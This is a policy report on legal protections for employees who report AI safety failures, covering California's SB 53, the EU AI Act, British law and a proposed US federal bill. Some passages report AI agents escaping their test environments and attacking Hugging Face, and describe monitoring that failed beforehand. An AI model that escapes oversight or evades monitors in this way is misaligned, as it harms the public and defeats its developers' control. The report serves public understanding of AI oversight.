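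Most of the disputed decisions at American companies are made outside Europe. But the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A decision in San Francisco can therefore break EU law, and an employee there can report it through the AI Office's tool. AIWI warns that EU law would not protect her from retaliation because, in its view, that protection covers only people whose contracts are governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch add that it also covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract.

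The directive does not limit protection to workers in the EU, so a dismissed Californian could try to rely on it. She would first have to persuade a European court that its country's employment law applied to her job. SB 53 would not help her much, because it does not list the AI Office among the recipients of a protected report. American securities fraud rules might protect her if her company had materially misled its shareholders, but AIWI notes that this requires a separate procedure. She would be safer if she also sent the facts to California's Attorney General.

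### Applying EU law to the invented case

Suppose the developer in the invented case sells its model in the EU, and the tester works in its Paris office under a French contract.

In variant C, she has strong evidence of a breach if the company also gives the false figure to the AI Office. If the figure appears only on the company's website, the link to the AI Act is weaker, but she can argue that the company is concealing a failure to mitigate a systemic risk.

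In variant B, skipping one round of tests may not violate the developer's duty to evaluate its models if the remaining tests were thorough. The employee's case would be stronger if the developer had signed the code and had promised that round of tests in its framework for complying with the code.

In variant A, she could report the 3% as a failure to mitigate a systemic risk, as could the contractor who ran the 400 attempts or the engineer who read the results in passing. But the Act does not specify an acceptable failure rate either, so a court might decide that she was describing a disagreement between experts rather than a breach. Her claim would be more convincing if she could show that the company had ignored evidence about its monitoring, or that independent specialists considered 3% indefensible.

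### Protected disclosures in Britain

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, so it never had to implement it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its staff there rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, to which Parliament added whistleblower protections in 1998. The Act protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, environmental damage, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these.

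The category of danger to health or safety is much wider than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It requires no breach of the law, no minimum number of victims and no particular kind of weapon. But the danger must already exist or be "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted as "more probable than not" in *Kraus v Penso*, a 2003 case about a breach of a legal obligation. A worker can argue that she need only show that people will probably be in danger, not that they will probably be harmed.

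The Act also covers failures outside Britain and breaches of foreign law. A DeepMind researcher in London could therefore report a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act, or of SB 53 if Google is a frontier developer, as a breach of a legal obligation. This matters because Britain has no comparable law on the safety of frontier models.

In Britain, the conditions for protection depend on whom an employee tells. They are lightest if she tells her employer or a lawyer. She can also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator the government has listed for a particular subject, if she reasonably believes the matter falls within its responsibilities and her information is substantially true. Britain has regulators for workplace safety, data protection and communications, but none whose main task is to supervise frontier AI models.

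Stricter conditions apply if she tells anyone else, such as a journalist or the EU's AI Office. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. She must also usually have told her employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or, where no prescribed person exists, the destruction of evidence. This last requirement doesn't apply if the failure is exceptionally serious. Unlike the EU directive, British law can protect someone who goes to the press after reporting only to her employer and being ignored.

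British law covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not job applicants, whistleblowers' relatives or people who run their own businesses. Most companies have no duty to set up a reporting channel or answer a report. A dismissed employee must show that the report was the main reason for her dismissal. This test is harder to meet than California's, although her employer must usually give evidence of its own reason. If she wins, there is no upper limit on compensation.

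The lifetime ban on criticism in some DeepMind contracts may still apply to criticism that is not a protected disclosure. The main reform of 2026, under the Employment Rights Act 2025, does not change this for AI staff. In April, it explicitly added sexual harassment to the subjects that workers may report.

### Applying British law to the invented case

If the tester worked in London, she could report the false statement in variant C and the skipped tests in variant B to her manager as breaches of SB 53, since British law also protects workers who report breaches of foreign law. Any other worker who had seen the evidence could do the same.

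In variant A, she could report the 3% as a danger to health or safety without predicting how many people might die. She would still need to explain why the answers put people in danger despite the company's monitoring, and her managers could argue that the chance of an attack was far below 50%. But a reasonable belief would be enough even if it proved wrong, and she would not have to show that the company had broken any law.

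Her position would become harder if her managers rejected the warning. The AI Office could examine her report if the company sold the model in the EU, but it is not a prescribed person in Britain. She would therefore be protected for contacting it only if she met the conditions that apply to going to a newspaper.

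## The proposed federal law and other US protections

An AI tester in Texas cannot use SB 53 or the European and British laws, and no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. She has to rely on a mix of securities law, state law and court decisions. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would give AI workers in every state the same protection, but Congress has not passed it.

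### What employees outside California can use today

Each federal whistleblower law covers a particular industry or kind of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to two whistleblower lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). If a publicly traded company such as Meta or Google's parent falsely announced that nobody had got past a model's safeguards, the Act could protect a tester who reported it for misleading shareholders. In variant A of the invented case, the Act would not protect the tester because the company publishes its 3% failure rate and so misleads nobody.

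The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect some people who do not work directly for a public company. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), an analysis from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors. A tester at a firm hired by Google may therefore be protected if she reports fraud at Google, although SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a biological risk.

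Two other federal rules could help in narrower cases. The SEC rule that OpenAI employees invoked in 2024 forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency, and the SEC can enforce it without showing that a contract silenced anyone. The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money if the case succeeds (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). A developer that used false test results to sell a model to a federal agency might face such a claim.

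Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegality. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, but Illinois is another. LawAI points out that the Illinois law protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". LawAI gives the example of a model that can teach terrorists to build and use conventional explosives. SB 53 would not protect an employee who warned about that danger, because conventional explosives are not among its listed weapons, but the Illinois law could.

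New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement. It is unclear whether either law has its own whistleblower protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists such protections as part of the framework emerging from these two laws and SB 53, but it could be referring only to those in SB 53. Whether the New York and Illinois laws include them matters less than it would in other states, because both states' general whistleblower laws already cover serious dangers.

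In a state without such a law, a dismissed employee may have only a common-law claim, based on earlier court decisions, that her employer violated a clearly established public policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether such a claim will succeed, so it gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to speak.

### What the federal bill would protect

Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress. The bill sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. It covers almost anyone who does paid work for a business, including contractors and former workers.

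| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees of frontier developers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Danger that breaks no law | Specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
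| Weak security | Only if it creates a catastrophic risk | Any lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI |
| Breach of the law | SB 53 | Federal law, if the breach relates to AI |
| Authorities | California's Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers must provide one | No requirement |

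The bill calls the lapse in the third row an "AI security vulnerability". This category would help the security engineer who thinks her company protects its model weights poorly. She would need only a reasonable belief that someone could steal the weights, whereas SB 53 requires her to link the theft to a catastrophe.

The bill's other category, an "AI violation", covers breaches of federal law and failures to respond to danger. Sayidali and colleagues apply it to the July attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment and had warned an agency, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her. The bill would have protected her for reasonably warning that the company was neglecting a substantial and specific danger, even if she expected no deaths.

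Under the federal bill, an employee would also be less likely than under SB 53 to lose protection by telling the wrong colleague. The bill would protect a tester who went to a company lawyer if she reasonably believed the lawyer had authority to investigate the problem or address it. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedure for aviation whistleblowers. The burden of proof would shift to the company much as it does under SB 53. If the Secretary reached no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, unless the employee had caused the delay in bad faith.

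The six-year limit that the Legal 500 describes for filing a claim under the bill applies only to the court action. An employee must first file a complaint, for which the aviation statute allows 90 days. Someone who spent a year looking for a lawyer could therefore lose her claim.

If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and her employer could not force her into arbitration before she sought relief.

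### Variant A under the federal bill

To report the published 3% as a danger under SB 53, the tester has to connect it to a catastrophe. Under the federal bill, she could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety without estimating a death toll. The bill would give the same protection to the contractor who ran the same attempts, and to the engineer who happened to read the results, provided he understood them well enough to form a reasonable belief about the danger.

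But she would also have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Her managers would reply that they had tested the model, published the result and set up monitoring. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this condition, which they consider unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and they fear that a company could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

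They also argue that the condition doubles what a whistleblower has to establish. This is partly right, but the bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She would not have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, only persuade a court that a sensible tester could think they were.

The condition could also leave the earliest warnings unprotected. If the tester told her supervisor about the 12 answers the afternoon she found them, the company would not yet have had time to respond. A court might stretch the wording to protect her, since Congress is unlikely to have wanted her to wait. Deleting the condition would remove the doubt.

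Trade secrets are another problem because the bill protects a "lawful act" and overrides confidentiality agreements but does not mention trade-secret law. The existing federal exemption might not help the tester in variant A, because the company may not have broken any law.

Variant B, in which the company skips a promised round of tests, would be harder to report under the federal bill than under California law. Skipping the tests breaks SB 53, but the only legal violations the federal bill covers are violations of federal law. An employee in California could still use the state's general whistleblower statute, while one in Texas would have to argue that the missing tests left a substantial danger unaddressed.

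### Changes that campaigners want

Gitau and colleagues support enacting the bill, ideally with amendments. They want it to cover breaches of state AI laws and to protect employees who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague report. They would also extend its protections to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Many outside evaluators work through unpaid partnerships, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer they examine.

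Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have disagreed about claims for lost equity. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. Suppose an engineer earns that median, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year. If a court left the equity out of her lost pay, the bill would double the remaining $278,500 to $557,000, which is what she would have earned anyway. She would get no extra compensation, and she might still lose shares due to vest in later years.

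Proposed amendments would fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, or 500 times California's $10,000 maximum. Other amendments would add a 90-day presumption of retaliation, protect foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer, and ban contracts that discourage reporting, even if the company never enforced them.

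They also ask for a court order that could keep an employee in her job during the case. The aviation procedure already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before a final decision, so the bill is probably stronger on this point than their analysis suggests.

The most contentious request is to protect employees who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues present this as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely if employees could alert the public to danger. That seems optimistic for biological risks, where publishing the evidence can itself be dangerous.

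Business groups complain that SB 53's wording on danger is subjective. That complaint would apply more strongly to the federal bill, which uses almost the same words without a casualty threshold to narrow them. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has protected government employees under this standard for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. Judges have experience with the phrase, but much less with evidence about AI models.

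### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

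In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, on another bill). The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. The Legal 500 does not report who objected or why.

Other AI legislation was also in trouble that week. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked a bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner. Senators were about to leave Washington to campaign.

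Unless Grassley's bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The most obvious way to pass it in December was as part of the defence bill, although by then the debate over that bill's AI provisions centred on chip exports.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto them. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government. But the whistleblower bill has sponsors in both parties, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat on an agenda that includes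 protection for AI whistleblowers.

### What a federal override would do to SB 53

In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). State and federal politicians from both parties objected, and many questioned the order's legal basis. An act of Congress would be a much greater threat to SB 53 than the order, because federal law can override (pre-empt) state law.

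In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with one section protecting AI whistleblowers and another replacing state laws on AI model development (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split it into separate bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

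The frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections, none on whistleblowers. One section would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. It is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, but would preserve generally applicable state laws.

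California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, would therefore survive. Section 1107.1 probably would too, because protection from retaliation is not one of the three subjects. A company could still argue that the section applies only to AI developers and that the anonymous channel, with its regular reports to the board, is a transparency duty.

The larger change would be to the breaches that employees can report. Federal duties would probably replace SB 53's duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. Since section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, a Californian employee could still report a skipped test if the developer had promised the test in its federal framework.

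In some cases an employee could report more under the FRONTIER Act than she can now. The Act would require companies to report any unauthorised access to model weights, even if it injured nobody, so she could expose a company that hid a harmless theft. Its framework duty would also cover some companies with too little revenue to fall under SB 53's, such as a start-up that earned $100 million but spent $2 billion on AI development over three years.

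The FRONTIER Act alone would give employees elsewhere new federal duties to monitor but no new federal protection for reporting a breach. Grassley's bill would add that protection, because breaking a framework promise would violate federal law under the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both bills, the tester's colleague in Texas could report variant B as easily as variant A. If it passed only the FRONTIER Act, she would depend on her state's whistleblower law.

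The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. It would be natural for the tester to raise the 3% with these assessors, but neither section 1107.1 nor Grassley's bill protects a report to a private assessor.

Trahan may settle much of the dispute over state law by changing the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that she was reworking it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. California could then keep any SB 53 duty at least as strict as its federal counterpart, and employees could continue to report breaches of it.

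## What an agency can do with an employee's report

The outcome of a report depends on what the agency can demand from the company, whether the agency's staff understand the evidence, and what the agency can order. Of the authorities the tester in the invented case might contact, only the EU's AI Office can insist on testing a model itself and demand changes without first going to court.

### Checking a promise and judging a safeguard

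To check a report that a company skipped a promised test, an official reads the company's published framework, asks for the test records and compares the two. A lawyer with no training in AI can do most of this.

A report that a safeguard is too weak takes much more work. An agency's experts might repeat the tester's 400 attempts and confirm her measurement, getting 10 harmful answers instead of her 12. A biologist would then have to judge how much those answers would help an amateur, and someone would have to find out whether the company's monitoring catches people who keep trying. Even if everyone agreed on how large the danger was, the agency would still need a rule for how much is too much.

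SB 53 contains no such rule. An agency can look for a standard elsewhere, but the company's own framework may be vague, and its competitors' practices may be no better than its own. Harm that has already happened is strong evidence of a weak safeguard, but that evidence comes too late to protect the people harmed.

### California's Attorney General

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can issue investigative subpoenas that require a company to produce documents or send witnesses to testify. SB 53 gives him no right to test a model, but he could subpoena the test log, and if he sued, he could ask the court to let his experts examine the model.

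OpenAI's case shows how slowly a subpoena can work. Bonta announced an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It otherwise answered Bonta's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to the complaint quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. In such a dispute, an employee could help a great deal by telling investigators which records exist and what to ask for.

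Bonta has to persuade a judge to order a company to change a safeguard. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he has also asked the judge in the OpenAI case to make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000. Counting every customer whom OpenAI misled as a separate violation could produce a far larger sum.

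The Institute for Law & AI warned in early 2026 that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. This is a fair criticism of SB 53. The law lets employees report catastrophic danger to him, but he can seek penalties under it only if a developer has violated one of its duties. If a report reveals no violation, all he can do under SB 53 is pass it to other authorities.

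The California Attorney General's general powers go further. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair business practices as well as unlawful and fraudulent ones, and public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies in place. Rob Bonta, the current Attorney General, is using both laws to argue that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If he wins, later Attorneys General will have a much clearer basis for acting on weak safeguards.

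The case would still be an imperfect precedent for the tester's report. Bonta can point to an actual attack, to assurances he calls misleading and to alleged breaches of OpenAI's internal policies. A company that published an honest 3% failure rate, and whose model had harmed nobody, would be much harder to sue. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. If judges compared a company's safeguards with its competitors', they might accept a weakness common to the whole industry.

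Bonta's office has been adding technical staff. Hirst and Hossain's *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* describes his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". He has also set up a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. These hires should help with test logs and computer records. Judging whether 12 answers would help someone build a biological weapon takes a different kind of specialist, and the announced posts do not include one.

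Ganz and Koch wrote that AI expertise in California's government "barely exists". They cited an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They did not say how many people answered, and both the survey and the article come from advocates. But employees who expect an agency to misunderstand them are unlikely to risk reporting, even if the agency has since improved.

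### California's Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services has weaker powers. It must review the critical safety incidents that developers report, but a report has to include only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 does not let the office demand the underlying records, question staff, test the model or order a change. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore right that the office lacks clear powers to compel companies to act. Its most useful power may be to pass a report to the Attorney General, who can issue a subpoena.

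Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The text of SB 53 gives little support to Ganz and Koch's argument that the office can specify what these assessments must contain and so force companies to find and report their own risks. The law requires the office to set up a way to submit the summaries, and lets it issue regulations accepting federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for California's.

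The narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits what the office learns. Losing control of a model normally counts only if someone is killed or injured, so OpenAI could have lost control of its agents 80 times and been required to report few or none of the incidents.

Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office that receives them is part of the state's cybersecurity centre, which suggests that it is better prepared to understand a stolen model than a weak biological filter. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot yet judge what the office has done with them.

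### Federal authorities

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is probably the federal body best suited to judging a safeguard. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI tests advanced models under agreements with their developers, but it cannot fine them, stop a release or require access to a model.

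In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the White House has kept its testing framework confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government may have a standard of adequacy, but an employee cannot consult it to see whether her company falls short. The September accord between Trump and six technology leaders on "robust internal controls" is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

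The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has more power. It can demand documents and testimony, and take companies to court over deceptive or unfair practices. It is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories over potential dangers to consumers. Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI* called this the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. The FTC would have a good case against a company that falsely claimed no attempt had got past its safeguards. To challenge an honestly published rate of 3% as unfair, it would have to show that the practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury. The Institute for Law & AI's observation that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks therefore still largely holds.

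### The European AI Office

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use them in stages:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
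3. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, denies access to the model or ignores a request for measures. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

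For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also impose a fine without a judge's approval, though it must first let the company respond, and the company can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. In California, the Attorney General has to win in court before the company must change anything, unless the judge grants a temporary order.

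The articles on demanding information and evaluating models do not mention compulsory interviews with staff. An employee who answers questions through the Office's secure inbox could therefore help by explaining what the documents leave out.

The Office should also receive fuller incident reports than California does. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories to the Code of Practice must send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident that analyzes the root cause and describes the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, may face more requests for information and model access, because the Office knows less about how they comply.

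The code comes closest to defining adequate safeguards in the area of security, where signatories must set a goal that covers at least insider threats and outside attackers who do not work for a state. If an employee reports that a contractor could steal the model weights, the Office can compare the company's defences with that goal. The Office has no comparable limit on how often a biological filter may fail.

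The Office can, however, judge a safeguard for itself. It can draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, who may also send it formal alerts about dangerous models. How well this works is unknown. The enforcement powers were little more than three months old in mid-November 2026, and no fine or restriction under them appears to have become public.

### The first figures

The first official figures on employees' reports in California are due from 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General begins producing yearly summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must also start giving the Legislature and the Governor similar yearly figures on critical safety incidents.

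These figures will be incomplete. The Attorney General does not have to count a report from an accountant who noticed a false statement, because she is not a covered employee. He also does not have to include reports that nobody has reviewed, or explain what happened to the reports that were reviewed. If only three people report in the first year, he may be able to publish little beyond that number without revealing who they are.

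The EU's figures will leave out reports made directly to the AI Office. In the United States, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of voluntary model reviews or disclose which companies took part.

### Variant B, the skipped tests

Suppose the tester tells California's Attorney General that her company skipped a promised second round of tests. His staff can start with public documents. SB 53 requires the developer to summarise, in its report on the model, the steps it took to follow its framework. If the summary mentions only one round, it may be evidence of the breach. If it describes two, the company may also have made a false statement.

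Bonta would next subpoena the test schedule, the results and the messages approving the release. He could also ask for any information the company had redacted from its published documents, which it would have to keep for five years. The case could stop here if the framework promised a second round only "as appropriate", or if the company gave as little in response as he alleges OpenAI did and his staff did not know what was missing. The tester could help by naming the meeting at which managers cancelled the second round.

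With good evidence, California Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue the company for up to $1 million. SB 53 does not provide for an order to run the tests the company skipped, but he could ask a judge for one under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. The company might run the tests and offer to settle. According to Mediafax, Bonta has said of xAI, which he is investigating over sexualised images made with Grok, that stopping a practice does not excuse past conduct. The company's model would probably stay on the market throughout the case.

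If she took the same report to the Office of Emergency Services, the office might not pursue it, because a skipped test is not a critical safety incident.

The AI Office could demand the same records and fine the company for supplying false ones. It could ask for the results of all the company's biological tests, not just the missing round, to protect the tester's identity. If the records left doubt about the model's safety, it could carry out the missing evaluation itself. The matter might end there if the new tests went well, since skipping one round does not necessarily break the AI Act.

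### Variant A, the published 3%

In variant A, the Attorney General can learn the failure rate without an employee's help. The tester can tell him what the 12 answers contained and whether the monitoring works. The Attorney General could also subpoena the log and hire a biologist to read it.

Suppose the biologist agrees that 3% is far too high. Bonta could argue that the company has broken its promise to "sufficiently reduce" the risk, but the company would answer that its framework leaves that judgement to the company, not the state. He could claim an unfair practice or a public nuisance, but he would have no attack to point to. He could also apply pressure without a lawsuit, as he did in 2025 when he wrote to 12 leading AI companies about chatbots' sexually inappropriate interactions with children, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney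 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The company could ignore a letter. The report would most likely stop with a lawyer who takes it seriously but cannot identify a violation.

The AI Office could go further and test the point on which the tester and her managers disagree. Its experts could open ordinary accounts and keep asking for help with a weapon. If the monitoring closed an account after six attempts, a user would have about a 17% chance (1 − 0.97^6) of getting at least one harmful answer first. If it allowed 50 attempts, the chance would be about 78%. The second result would be much stronger evidence of a serious systemic risk, and the Office could then ask for better monitoring and fine the company if it refused.

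The report could still stall if the Office lacked enough specialists to test the model or accepted a modest improvement in talks with the company. If the Office demanded more, the company could ask the Court of Justice to decide whether the risk justified the demand. The judges would face the same question the tester and her managers disagreed about, with better evidence but still no agreed limit on acceptable risk.

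## What employees' disclosures about AI safeguards have led to, 2024 to 2026

Few of the AI employees whose warnings have become public took them to a government agency. Most raised them with their managers, and some later spoke to the press, posted on social media or resigned. Their disclosures have changed one company's contracts and much of the public debate about AI, but there is little sign that they have led a frontier developer to strengthen a safeguard.

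### Three internal warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said that he had written a memo about the company's security and taken his concerns to the board, and that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was a pretext. He had also refused to sign a letter in which OpenAI staff demanded that the board resign. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week. No security changes resulting from the memo appear to have become public.

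The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had also raised concerns inside the company about a product launch and child safety. OpenAI denies that these concerns led to her dismissal. As with Aschenbrenner, outsiders cannot tell which side is right, and no resulting change to a safeguard appears to be public.

The best-documented warning came from two OpenAI employees some months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees, who did not have permission to speak publicly, said that OpenAI added no security protocols after the warning. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, published the story on 29 September,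 and The Straits Times republished it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

Independent security researchers had a similar experience, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. They found bugs that let them read OpenAI staff's internal messages, and they said the company at first disregarded them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for safety issues, and acted immediately on the flaws the researchers found. In the published excerpts of his statement, he did not deny the email exchange.

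The emails are better evidence than most whistleblowers can offer, because they date from before the attack and journalists have read them. They do not prove that more monitoring would have prevented it, though OpenAI has since provided some evidence for this. In late October, it said that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). An attack is easier to catch once its course is known, so the replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked in July. But even half that warning would have given staff time to shut the agents down.

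OpenAI strengthened the safeguard the two employees had worried about, but only after the attack. It also promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The emails in which staff warned executives about inadequate monitoring may still help the California Attorney General in court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed its models without adequate monitoring, which the emails would help him prove, and that it "ignored or missed signs" of the agents' escape in the weeks before the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

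SB 53 could have protected the two employees for sending the emails. It covers reports to executives with authority over them, and a cyberattack by unsupervised agents is one of the kinds of catastrophe it lists, though the employees would have needed good grounds to expect damage on the scale the law requires. It would not protect them for talking to The New York Times. Yet Congress learned of the warnings from the newspaper, not from OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already written to the company about the attack, and he and his colleagues say that its reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings.

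### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He was alarmed by events at another company, which METR had described days earlier in its late-August report on the Hugging Face attack. According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested.

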